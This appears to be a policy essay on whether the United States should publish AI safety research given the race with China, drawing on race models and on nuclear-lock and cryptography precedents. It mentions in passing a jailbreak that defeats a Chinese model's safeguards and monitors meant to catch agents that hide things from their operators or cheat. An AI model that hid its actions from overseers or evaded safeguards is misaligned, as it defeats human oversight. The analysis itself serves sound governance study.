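| 150 | 6% | 9 |
| 167 | 6% | 10 |
| 200 | 6% | 12 |

The method reduces accidents only if China uses fewer than about 1.67 times as many agents as before. If China uses twice as many, expected accidents rise from 10 to 12.

This could happen even if the number of agents stayed the same. If China kept 100 agents but moved 20 of them to military sites, where an accident did five times as much damage, the expected damage would rise from 10 to 10.8.

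Nobody knows how strongly Chinese organisations would react. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive model of competition between AI developers, points out that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of safety measures such as seat belts without cancelling it. Competition makes AI different, because a company that declines the extra risk may lose to one that accepts it.

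If pressed hard, the objection would also rule out too much. RAND acknowledges that even talks about risk management could have the same effect. So could China's own safety research, or an American warning about a flaw in a Chinese system, and few Americans would want their government to keep quiet about a fault in a Chinese reactor. The size of the reaction therefore matters more than whether there is one.

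### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a game-theory model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. A team with skill of 0.8 and precautions of 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with skill of 0.6 and precautions of 0.2, which scores 0.4. The winning team's AI then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

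How much the teams will risk depends on their enmity, or how much each minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose skill ranges from 0 to 1 and no team knows its own skill or anyone else's. Two teams with enmity of 1 then face a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams with the same enmity face an 80% chance. If two teams have enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety.

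Publication could change some of the variables in this model, although shared safety knowledge is not one of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to build trust, and in the model lower enmity always reduces the risk. The risk also falls when a team gains less by skipping precautions. A safety method that improves performance, as OpenAI's step-by-step grading did, should reduce that gain.

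Publication would increase the risk if it helped a laggard catch up. When the teams know one another's skill and enmity is 1, the leader takes precautions equal to its lead, so a lead of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.3 means 70%. Even a country that cares only about safety therefore has reason to worry about capability spillover.

In that model only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers races in which the losers can cause one too, and suggests sharing safety knowledge with the leader. While American companies lead, that means getting good safety research to them. Publication does this, but it also gives the research to everyone else.

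### When a safer technology tempts rivals to use it

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states instead of teams. Each state learns more about a dangerous technology over time. In each period it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, which would be worse for each state than losing.

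A simplified example shows how a safety improvement can backfire. Suppose a state assigns a loss of 100 to a disaster and a loss of 30 to losing the race. If it waits, its rival has a 60% chance of winning, so the expected loss is 18. If it deploys now, it wins unless there is a disaster. At a 20% risk of disaster, the expected loss from deploying is 20, so the state waits. If a safety method cuts the risk to 15%, that expected loss falls to 15, so the state deploys. The chance that it causes a disaster then rises from zero to 15%.

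Now suppose that the harm from losing would be 60. The expected harm from waiting is 36, so the state would have deployed even at a 20% risk of disaster. The same safety method now lowers that risk to 15% without changing the decision to deploy.

The full model behaves similarly. In one case with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard may hold back, and above 20% the leader may too. Each time a safety improvement takes the risk below one of these thresholds, the overall chance of disaster jumps. Once both states always deploy their most powerful versions, further improvements reduce that chance. Higher enmity raises the thresholds, so a safety improvement is more likely to help when the rivals dislike each other more.

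According to the published summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, risk compensation will reduce or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when competitors are not deploying them. The thresholds depend on numbers the researchers chose, so 17% is not an estimate for any real weapon. The researchers also assumed that states would settle on the least dangerous stable outcome, and real governments may do worse.

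Modeling Cooperation is more sceptical that sharing safety research could increase the total danger. In its model, companies trade safety against performance, and competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, leaving deployed systems as risky as before. Risk increases overall only under two restrictive assumptions, and the group considers this case "highly unlikely to apply in practice". If companies already push performance to its practical limit, safety improvements always help, because companies cannot trade them for more performance. The model does not allow for a safety method that raises that limit, as preference training arguably did.

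### Trust, transparency and knowing when to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each decide when to permanently stop advancing a technology. They note that the firms could also represent the United States and China. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster comes from developing the technology, so it grows as the leader goes further and disappears once both firms have stopped.

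A firm that can see its rival's decisions compares the percentage by which its profits would grow if it advanced a little further with the risk of disaster from doing so. Once the risk is larger, the firm is willing to stop, provided that its rival stops too. Safer technology delays that point, so the firms may go further.

In one of the paper's examples, the firms stop after at most about 3.5 units of time. If they go that far, the chance that disaster has struck by then is 78%. If a safety method halves the danger at every stage, the limit moves to 5.2 units and the chance of disaster rises to 83%. The paper does not report these probabilities, but they follow from its formulas. The firms accept the extra danger because they will have more advanced technology to profit from if they survive, but other people are exposed to the same disaster and get none of those profits.

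The paper mainly examines firms that cannot immediately see whether a rival has stopped. If they find out too slowly, both may race forever, because a firm that stops first would lose ground for too long before its rival responded. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how strongly a firm believes its rival is the sort that would ever stop. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, the chance that two sensible firms never stop becomes very small.

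Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always help. It makes stopping first safer, since a sensible rival will soon follow. But it also makes it less risky to keep going until the rival has visibly stopped, and with moderate trust this can prevent a mutual stop that would otherwise have worked. Even faster news makes the mutual stop work again.

In issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark reads the paper as an argument for sharing information about AI development and for tools that check whether companies are telling the truth. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to be checked. His reading implies that published safety research could help in this model if it includes reliable ways to verify what a rival is doing. Research that only makes development less dangerous could hurt.

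In a related result, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that an agreement to slow down together cannot hold if the danger is low, because each firm does better by racing, but can hold if the danger is high, even when firms take a long time to deploy the models they have built. A method that made AI somewhat safer might therefore remove the fear that keeps both sides in the agreement.

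| Model | Shared safety knowledge lowers risk if | It raises risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | It builds trust, or makes skipping precautions less rewarding | It helps a laggard draw level |
| Stafford and colleagues | Rivals already deploy their most powerful systems, or the improvement is very large | Rivals were holding back and a modest improvement persuades them to deploy |
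| Modeling Cooperation | Companies already push performance to its limit, or the improvement is large | Only under unusual assumptions, though competition may cancel the benefit |
| Fudenberg and Koh | It helps rivals who trust each other see that the other has stopped | It makes development less dangerous, so rivals go further before stopping |

### Which model is closest to China?

Chinese companies that release chatbots look like the reckless competitors in these models. DeepSeek released V4 Pro although a publicly known jailbreak defeated its safeguards almost every time. A company willing to release a model in that condition is unlikely to become much bolder because of a better safety method. Risk compensation is therefore a weak reason to keep research on chatbots secret.

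The Chinese military may be different. Stafford and colleagues reported in 2022 that major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of killing civilians by mistake or escalating a crisis. A small improvement in reliability might persuade a government to field such weapons long before they were safe enough. The researchers suggest that it may sometimes be better to hold back safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially, and to work on safer versions of less powerful weapons that states could use instead.

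Models of technology races differ on whether it is dangerous for China to catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead makes the leader careless. Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard with usable technology and a bitter rival takes the greatest risks while it is behind, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. China seems to fit the description of this laggard fairly well, since the Institute for Progress puts it only about eight months behind. But in the same model, a laggard without usable technology gives up, so helping one become capable could make the race more dangerous. *Information in Risky Technology Races* warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own, and the differences between these models support that warning.

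### Control as a strategic asset

Even if better methods caused no extra accidents, Americans might not want the Chinese government to have AI that does exactly what it is told. A navy that sends 100 drones to sink a warship needs them to leave a passing ferry alone and to turn back when ordered. Research that makes agents accept correction would be as useful to the Chinese navy as to the American one.

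Dependable AI would also be useful to the police. Suppose a security bureau wants to search a city's messages for plans to protest. An unreliable agent may flag so many jokes and false leads that officers soon stop reading its reports. Some human officers will ignore a neighbour's name when they find it, but a well-controlled AI system would report it. A monitor that catches agents concealing things from their operators would make such a system more dependable, whatever its inventors intended.

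Censors could benefit too. RAND points out that preference training can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as values Americans would support.

Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the American software company AE Studio, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* in June 2025 that alignment is a field the United States should try to win. RLHF had helped turn language models into valuable products, and he expected later alignment breakthroughs to be more valuable still. He thought a country that could keep powerful AI aligned with its wishes would have systems that reliably served its interests, so he wanted government and industry to race to fund the research. His company does alignment research, so it could benefit from that funding.

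His argument supports funding alignment research more clearly than most safety arguments do, because it does not depend on anyone fearing a catastrophe. But if alignment gives a country power over its rivals, publishing an alignment breakthrough gives some of that power away. Someone who accepts his reasoning should want to spend more on the research and be more selective about releasing it.

His main example complicates this conclusion. OpenAI published its work on RLHF in early 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Chinese companies could read the paper, but OpenAI still had the model, data and staff to build a product first. An open method can give its inventors a temporary advantage. That advantage is smaller for a method like Stanford's formula, which other laboratories can adopt easily.

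Treating alignment as a prize may also make the competition more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. If officials in Washington and Beijing both believed that the next alignment breakthrough would decide the competition, they would have more reason to deploy it before testing it properly.

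Publishing a safety method also prevents Washington from offering it to China in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, examines bargains in which a leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. In this model, the leader has a reason to keep its promise, because a laggard that keeps learning could rejoin the race. Money would not work as well, since a leader that got far enough ahead could stop paying. When the rewards for winning are high, such a bargain requires a gap between the two that is neither too small nor too large. The model covers technical knowledge in general, and it is unclear whether China would accept safety methods in such a trade.

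### How bad would a Chinese victory be?

How much the control argument should worry Americans depends on how bad they think a Chinese success in AI would be compared with an AI disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1) gains nothing when the rival's AI becomes safer. A team with lower enmity gains something.

The following example uses invented numbers and assumes a single race with one winner. Before publication, the United States has a 70% chance of winning, and its AI has a 95% chance of being safe. China has a 30% chance of winning, and its AI has a 90% chance of being safe. Publishing a method raises the chance that China's AI is safe to 94%, but it also raises China's chance of winning to 32%.

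| Outcome | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| The United States wins safely | 66.5% | 64.6% |
| China wins safely | 27.0% | 30.1% |
| Disaster | 6.5% | 5.3% |

Publication makes a disaster less likely but a Chinese victory more likely. On these figures, the United States gains only if it considers a Chinese victory less than about 38% as bad as a disaster. If the method had no effect on who won, the United States would gain as long as it considered a Chinese victory less bad than a disaster. Two Americans who agreed on every technical fact could therefore disagree about publishing if one feared Chinese power more than the other.

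*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and permanent authoritarian rule ("lock-in") as separate dangers of advanced AI. Better alignment mainly addresses the first and could make some of the others worse. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects people to lose control of superintelligent AI by default, so they would probably accept a good deal of extra Chinese power to avoid that. They do not treat lock-in as a specifically Chinese danger, and they rate the risks of war, bad lock-in and loss of control as high if the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.

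### Would Americans want Chinese military AI to fail?

Defenders of publication answer that unreliable military AI is dangerous to both sides. RAND itself lists crises caused by failures of autonomous military systems among the problems that may call for international cooperation. Stafford and colleagues describe an AI adviser that misreads intelligence, concludes that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. They also cite researchers who fear that automated systems on opposing sides could set each other off, as trading programs have sometimes done in stock market crashes. The United States may benefit if Chinese missiles miss, but it has no reason to want Chinese warning systems to report American missiles that don't exist.

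But commanders may come to trust a better system too much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a warning system produces four false alarms a year and commanders act on one false alarm in 1,000. The chance of a mistaken attack is about 0.4% a year. If an improved system produces one false alarm a year, but commanders trust it more and act on one in 100, the chance rises to 1%. If the system improves enough to produce only one false alarm in ten years, the chance falls to 0.1%, even with the extra trust. The reply is therefore stronger for a large improvement than for a small one. Xi and Trump's agreement that humans should take part in military decisions would limit the problem if both armies kept to it and the officers did more than approve whatever the system recommended.

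The reply also does not apply to a deliberate war. If China attacked Taiwan, drones that reliably found their targets would kill more people than drones that got lost, and American sailors could be among them. Whether the United States would benefit depends on whether a method mainly helps a system recognise its own mistakes or complete a mission. Teaching an AI adviser to say when its evidence is weak would do more to prevent an accidental war than to win a planned one. A method that keeps a group of drones working after an enemy has taken over some of them would probably be more useful for winning a planned war.

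China also has its own reasons to make AI controllable. The Communist Party insists on commanding the army, so it will not want weapons that ignore orders. Officials punish companies for politically unacceptable answers, so they will want chatbots to be predictable. RAND noted that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, and suggested that Americans could learn from China's experience with it. China would therefore work on control even if every American paper were secret, and the secrecy could mostly just delay that work.

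A delay of a few months would matter most for a method that could soon change the outcome of a war. Delaying a general method of monitoring agents would leave the Chinese army with somewhat less dependable tools for a while, but it would also leave Chinese companies running poorly monitored agents on the same internet that Americans use.

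## What happened when the United States shared safety technology with rivals before?

In the 1960s American officials explained to the Soviet Union how to lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. In the late 1970s American officials tried to restrict university research on encryption because foreign governments could read the papers. RAND and Bucknall et al. both treat the nuclear locks as a precedent for sharing AI safety research. The encryption dispute is closer to the AI case in one respect, because it was about open academic papers.

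### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon cannot arm until somebody enters the right code, so a thief or rogue officer could not use it to set off a nuclear explosion. Later versions also disabled the weapon after a few wrong codes.

Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, helped push for locks on American nuclear weapons. In 1960 he toured NATO bases in Europe and saw American bombs on allied aircraft with a single American sentry guarding them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons that NATO forces would use.

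Those locks could not stop a Soviet officer from launching a missile without permission, so Washington had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union because both governments saw a benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

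The Soviet Union later put locks on its nuclear weapons. But its leaders already had strong reasons to stop their officers from using them without permission, so they might well have developed locks without the American explanation.

### Why China and Pakistan did not get them

In the early 1980s Agnew, who had left Los Alamos to run a company, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes the trip. The Chinese gave him free access to the base and let him take rock samples home for American scientists to analyse. They also asked for help with permissive action links. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. He thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

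The legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, or to help countries that aren't nuclear powers build them. The locks are not weapons, and China counts as a nuclear power under the treaty because it tested a bomb before 1967. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had a different reason for not sharing the locks with China in the early 1990s. Officials feared that the technology would reveal too much about American weapons.

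Some officials had the same fear about Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001, when Americans worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle in Pakistan's case, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power. Officials also expected Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness if they had better locks. RAND fears the same kind of risk compensation with Chinese AI.

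According to the Times, Pakistani officials, for their part, suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A published AI method largely avoids this problem, because Chinese engineers can inspect it and write their own version.

### When is it safe to share?

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether a country shares safety technology with a rival depends on how much it must reveal about its weapons to explain a safety feature, and on whether the two countries' experts already know each other.

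These conditions are connected. An early lock was little more than a coded switch, and an American could describe it without discussing any particular warhead. Engineers built later locks deep inside the weapon, so an American could not explain where to put one, or how a thief might get around it, without saying something about how the warhead works. Written instructions may also not be enough for a complicated device. The two countries' engineers would then have to work together and trust each other not to ask or tell too much.

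Evidence from Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, suggests that American nuclear experts had less early contact with their Chinese counterparts than with their Soviet ones. Thousands of scientists met at conferences on civilian nuclear energy in Geneva in 1955 and 1958, after the Soviet Union had joined the effort to share such research. The People's Republic of China was absent because it did not yet represent China at the United Nations. When Agnew dined in Washington in 1979 with a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang, he did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb.

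By the early 1990s, lack of contact was less of an obstacle. Chinese weapons scientists had visited Los Alamos in 1988, and Americans had toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites in 1990. Washington still withheld the nuclear weapon locks. Lack of contact therefore explains the first refusal better than the later one. Friendly relations between experts were evidently not enough when officials thought the technology was too revealing. Contact also had uses for intelligence, since three of the five Americans on the 1990 visit worked with foreign intelligence analysts.

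The United States shared much more where the technology had little to do with weapon design. From 1984 its laboratories taught Chinese scientists how to measure and track nuclear material so that nobody could divert it unnoticed. By July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long visits. Hecker credits their group with laying the foundation of China's system for tracking nuclear material, which they first applied at two power stations.

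In 1994 Hecker found safety and security practices at a Beijing nuclear institute lax or missing, and he saw them change dramatically over some 40 later visits. His laboratory ran some of these exchanges, so he is not a neutral witness. He also acknowledges that China is becoming a nuclear power on the scale of Russia and the United States, though he thinks Americans exaggerate how much stolen secrets contributed.

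American and Chinese AI experts know each other better than the weapons scientists did in 1979, and they have written many papers together. RAND observed in January 2025 that China had no official counterpart to the US government's AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the body that has since emerged, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

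At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss AI safety. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". Such relationships can also lapse. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre together outside Beijing ten years ago, but official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, continues the discussions among experts, who met at the centre in July.

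### The dispute over publishing codes

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, the science of codes. Two offices that wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, perhaps by courier, which was impractical for thousands of businesses that had no previous contact. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two parties to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap.

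Suppose a bank and a customer publicly agree to use the numbers 2 and 11. The bank secretly picks 3, raises 2 to that power and sends the answer, 8. The customer secretly picks 4 and raises 2 to that power, which gives 16. She divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. The bank then raises 5 to the power of 3, the customer raises 8 to the power of 4, and both divide by 11. Each gets a remainder of 4, which is their key, although neither sent it. An eavesdropper could crack this version by trying a few numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with ordinary computers when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

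The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, considered the technique classified, though it acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material. Its officials feared that foreign governments would adopt codes the agency could not break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, or learn how to attack American ones. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, raises the opposing concern that too much secrecy about encryption could leave American businesses, which increasingly depended on electronic data, open to foreign sabotage.

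In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers that it might be breaking arms export law. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work. A Stanford lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that if a court disagreed, the university could not go to jail for him (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014). At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work because the university could defend a professor more easily than students. The students stood beside him on the stage.

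Justice Department lawyers concluded in a nonbinding May 1978 opinion that using the arms rules to block such research in advance was unconstitutional, according to Pierce (1984) in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*. Inman also sought a new law, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one.

He turned to voluntary review instead. A study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel proposed that authors send papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, and nobody had to comply. The one dissenter, George Davida, had received a government secrecy order for an encryption device he had invented. He argued that it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge directly useful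 in real systems, and that voluntary review could become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Pierce, citing a 1982 book about the agency, wrote that researchers had almost entirely ignored the review. That seems too harsh for the early period, since the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the review lasted about a decade and broke down as uses for cryptography multiplied.

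The NSA had more success with technical standards. IBM had designed a code for general use with a key of 64 binary digits. The agency wanted 48, and they compromised on 56. Each digit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a codebreaker had only 1/256 as many to try as with 64 digits. In April 1993, the White House announced a voluntary encryption scheme that was also meant to serve law enforcement, according to the computing society ACM (1994). Few people bought the devices that used it, and by 2000 the government had relaxed most of its export controls on commercial encryption.

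Inman later said that the damage had been smaller than he feared because few people outside governments wanted encryption at first. If he had the choice again, he said, he would be more interested in how quickly strong encryption could protect companies, and he mentioned the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. Outsiders can't fully check his assessment because what the NSA could read remains secret. The damage may also have been limited partly because the NSA succeeded in weakening the encryption standard.

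Hellman had second thoughts too. He would still have done most of the work, but he regretted letting his ego decide how he fought the dispute. AI researchers who judge whether their own papers are safe to publish face a similar conflict of interest.

### How far do the comparisons hold?

| Question | Nuclear locks | Cryptography | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the knowledge? | A few government laboratories | One powerful agency and a few dozen academics | Companies, universities and state institutes in both countries |
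| Can safety be separated from performance? | Yes, for early locks | No | Mostly for monitoring, hardly at all for preference training |
| Must the rival adopt it? | Yes, or Americans gain little | Yes, or Americans lose little | Yes, for most gains and losses |
| Can anyone reverse the release? | No, but later designs can stay secret | No | No, but many methods soon go out of date |

NSA reviewers could keep up with cryptography because the field was tiny and the agency was expert in it. Wallerstein pointed out that other sciences lacked these advantages. Chinese groups now publish dozens of papers on frontier AI safety every month, and no American agency can block those papers.

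The nuclear comparison is even weaker on this point. In 1962 the United States had knowledge that the Soviet Union could get mainly from Americans, whereas Chinese researchers already understand most published AI methods and sometimes improve on them. Even in cryptography, secrecy did not protect the central idea: British government scientists discovered public-key cryptography a few years before Diffie and Hellman and kept it secret until 1997, but the Americans discovered it anyway.

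A lock on a nuclear weapon does not make its explosion larger. Monitoring is the closest equivalent in AI. Preference training is less similar because it makes a model more useful as well as safer. Some evaluations also fail Ding's test of how much an explanation reveals, because questions that measure whether a model can help make a chemical weapon may contain sensitive information about such weapons.

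Preference training is more like encryption, where the same code can protect a bank transfer or an embassy's cables. Encryption's history also shows how hard it is to predict which research will matter. The NSA approved a National Science Foundation grant for Ronald Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, an encryption system that came to protect much of the internet's traffic. The agency's historians later complained that his proposal had been too general for reviewers to spot the threat. Interpretability research is just as hard to judge in advance, as the path from induction heads to H3 showed.

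Americans benefited from explaining the locks only if the Soviet armed forces installed them, and one government could order that. China has many AI developers, and users can remove the safeguards from models they download. The work on tracking nuclear material suggests that recipients may need more than a paper. Chinese specialists spent long periods in American laboratories, and Hecker thinks China's participation in the International Atomic Energy Agency was also essential. AI has no comparable agency.

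The harm from sharing cryptography research depended on how widely people used it. Demand for encryption grew slowly, and Hellman notes that people who use strong encryption often choose bad keys or make other mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages. This record is only partly reassuring about AI. Alibaba adopted Stanford's formula quickly because the formula improved Alibaba's model. Methods that mainly protect other people may spread much more slowly. If so, the United States would experience the harms of publication before most of the benefits.

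Nobody could take back information about encryption or hydrogen bomb design once it was public. When MIT researchers offered a report on RSA encryption to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, 7,000 people asked for it. In 1979 a federal court stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb worked, but the government dropped the case after another publication released the information.

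An AI paper is as hard to withdraw as a cryptography paper, but its contents usually lose value sooner. In 1982 the NSA was designing codes meant to last until 2030, and some equipment still in use dated from soon after the Second World War. AI companies replace their models within months, and a training trick that matters today may be obsolete in two years. A mistaken release would therefore usually do less harm in AI than in cryptography, unless it revealed something general about how models reason.

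## What would secrecy, delay or selective release achieve?

Washington can usually keep a research result from China only until a Chinese group works it out independently or someone leaks it.

Suppose an American university team finishes an alignment method in January, and a company in Hangzhou needs two months to put a published method to work. If the team publishes at once, the company will be using the method by March. If the team keeps it secret, the company's engineers will have an equivalent working by October. But if a former team member describes the method to a friend at the company in May, the company will have it working by July, and secrecy will have delayed the company by four months instead of seven.

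Officials would not know these dates in advance, so they would have to estimate probabilities. Suppose that each month a Chinese group has a 10% chance of finding the method and there is a 4% chance of a leak. The chance of the secret lasting through a given month is then 0.90 × 0.96, or about 86%, and it would last a little over seven months on average.

| Invented case | Chance that the secret ends in a given month | Average life of the secret |
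|---|---|---|
| One Chinese group is looking, with a 4% chance of a leak | 13.6% | 7.4 months |
| One group is looking, and nobody ever leaks | 10% | 10 months |
| Five groups are looking and publish what they find, with a 4% chance of a leak | 43.3% | 2.3 months |
| One group is looking, and ten allied institutes also hold the secret, each adding a 1% chance of a leak | 21.9% | 4.6 months |

Chinese researchers publish dozens of safety papers a month, so several groups may well be working on the same problem. If they are, even perfect security would do little to keep a finding secret, because the main risk is that another group will discover it independently.

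The few cases so far suggest that withholding a model or its training method delays others by months rather than years. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version about six months later, partly to show that a malicious group could do the same. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published a comparable model, along with its training method, four months later.

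DeepSeek had already done much of the groundwork, but o1 had also shown that the approach worked. An agency could avoid revealing that a method works by classifying it before any company built a product with it, but then the method would not improve any American product.

Research kept secret can still leak. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while he was secretly working with two Chinese companies. University groups would find it harder than Google does to keep secrets, because they host visitors and their students leave.

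### How much would a few months matter?

RAND thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, and the Institute for Progress puts the current American lead over China at about eight months. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Epoch's figure does not compare countries, since some American models are open and some Chinese ones are closed.

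Seven months of secrecy delays China by seven months on one method, and a single method is a small part of what makes a model good. Suppose a preference-training method improves a model about as much as two weeks of ordinary progress. The American lead is then two weeks longer while the method stays secret, and afterward it returns to what it was. To lengthen the lead by two months, Washington would have to keep about four such methods secret at the same time. It probably pays for less than a fifth of the field's work, and it could not stop companies or foreign universities from publishing something similar.

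RAND is describing a future in which AI systems do much of the research. If progress ran four times as fast, each month of lead would contain four times as much progress. But Chinese laboratories with similar systems would also rediscover methods faster. If their monthly chance of finding a secret rose from 10% to 40%, the secret would last 2.4 months on average instead of 7.4. The field would make about as much progress in those 2.4 months as it now makes in nine and a half, so the secret would be worth only slightly more than it is today.

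The case for withholding is much stronger if American laboratories get such systems well before Chinese ones do. A short delay might then cover the period that matters most.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot check a secret method. Suppose a new monitor for AI agents misses one type of cheating, and each research group that can study the monitor has a 10% chance per month of discovering this flaw. The inventors alone would take ten months on average to find it, while ten groups would probably find it within two. Until someone does, a bank that relies on the monitor will think its agents are safer than they are.

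The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work is discussed in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), argued that public software code helps defenders more than hackers. Programmers can rarely keep flaws hidden for long, and they fix flaws when they learn of them. Armies have no such reason to publish maps of their minefields, because outsiders can tell them little about where the mines are.

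Safety tools are more like software in this respect. In 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and shifted effort elsewhere. They could make that comparison because other researchers had published the sparse autoencoder method.

Secrecy would also drive researchers away. Doctoral students need publications to get jobs, and classified work normally requires American citizenship. Foreign students earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science, so a professor who took a classified alignment project might have to leave most of her group out of it. Some researchers would move to companies or to Britain, which funds similar research.

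American safety work would slow down as well. Engineers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic most need a better way to control agents, but few of them hold security clearances. If the government cleared enough of them for the method to be useful, it would also raise the chance of a leak. University teams would repeat mistakes that other teams had already made, because they could not read one another's results.

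If the United States restricted publication, China might restrict its own releases in response. American laboratories have trained models with DeepSeek's GRPO and run safety experiments on Qwen models, and they would then lose access to some Chinese methods and models. Chinese officials are already considering limits for other reasons, so American openness would not guarantee Chinese openness.

A short delay carries most of these costs in a milder form. Classification carries all of them for as long as it lasts.

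### When does publication help defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, offer a way to judge whether publishing research would help people who want to misuse it more than people trying to stop them. In their framework, publication helps an attacker less if he could discover the same thing himself or get it from other attackers. How much it helps also depends on whether he reads and understands research, how much money and skill he would need besides the paper, and whether he could use knowledge meant for defence to attack.

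The same questions apply to defenders. For them, it also matters how many more people will look for a solution once the problem is public, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it will be to get everyone to adopt it.

Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks, and computers install it automatically. Publishing a flaw in locks helps them less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and owners had no simple and complete remedy except to give up master keys. Publishing uranium enrichment technology helps defenders even less, because knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bomb shelter.

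Many misuses of AI resemble the locks. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of open science.

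There is a stronger case for publishing alignment research than the work they had in mind, because an alignment paper often includes a fix for the problem it describes. They note in an appendix that when the danger is an accident, developers can fix the technology itself. A company can install a published monitor across all its agents in a day.

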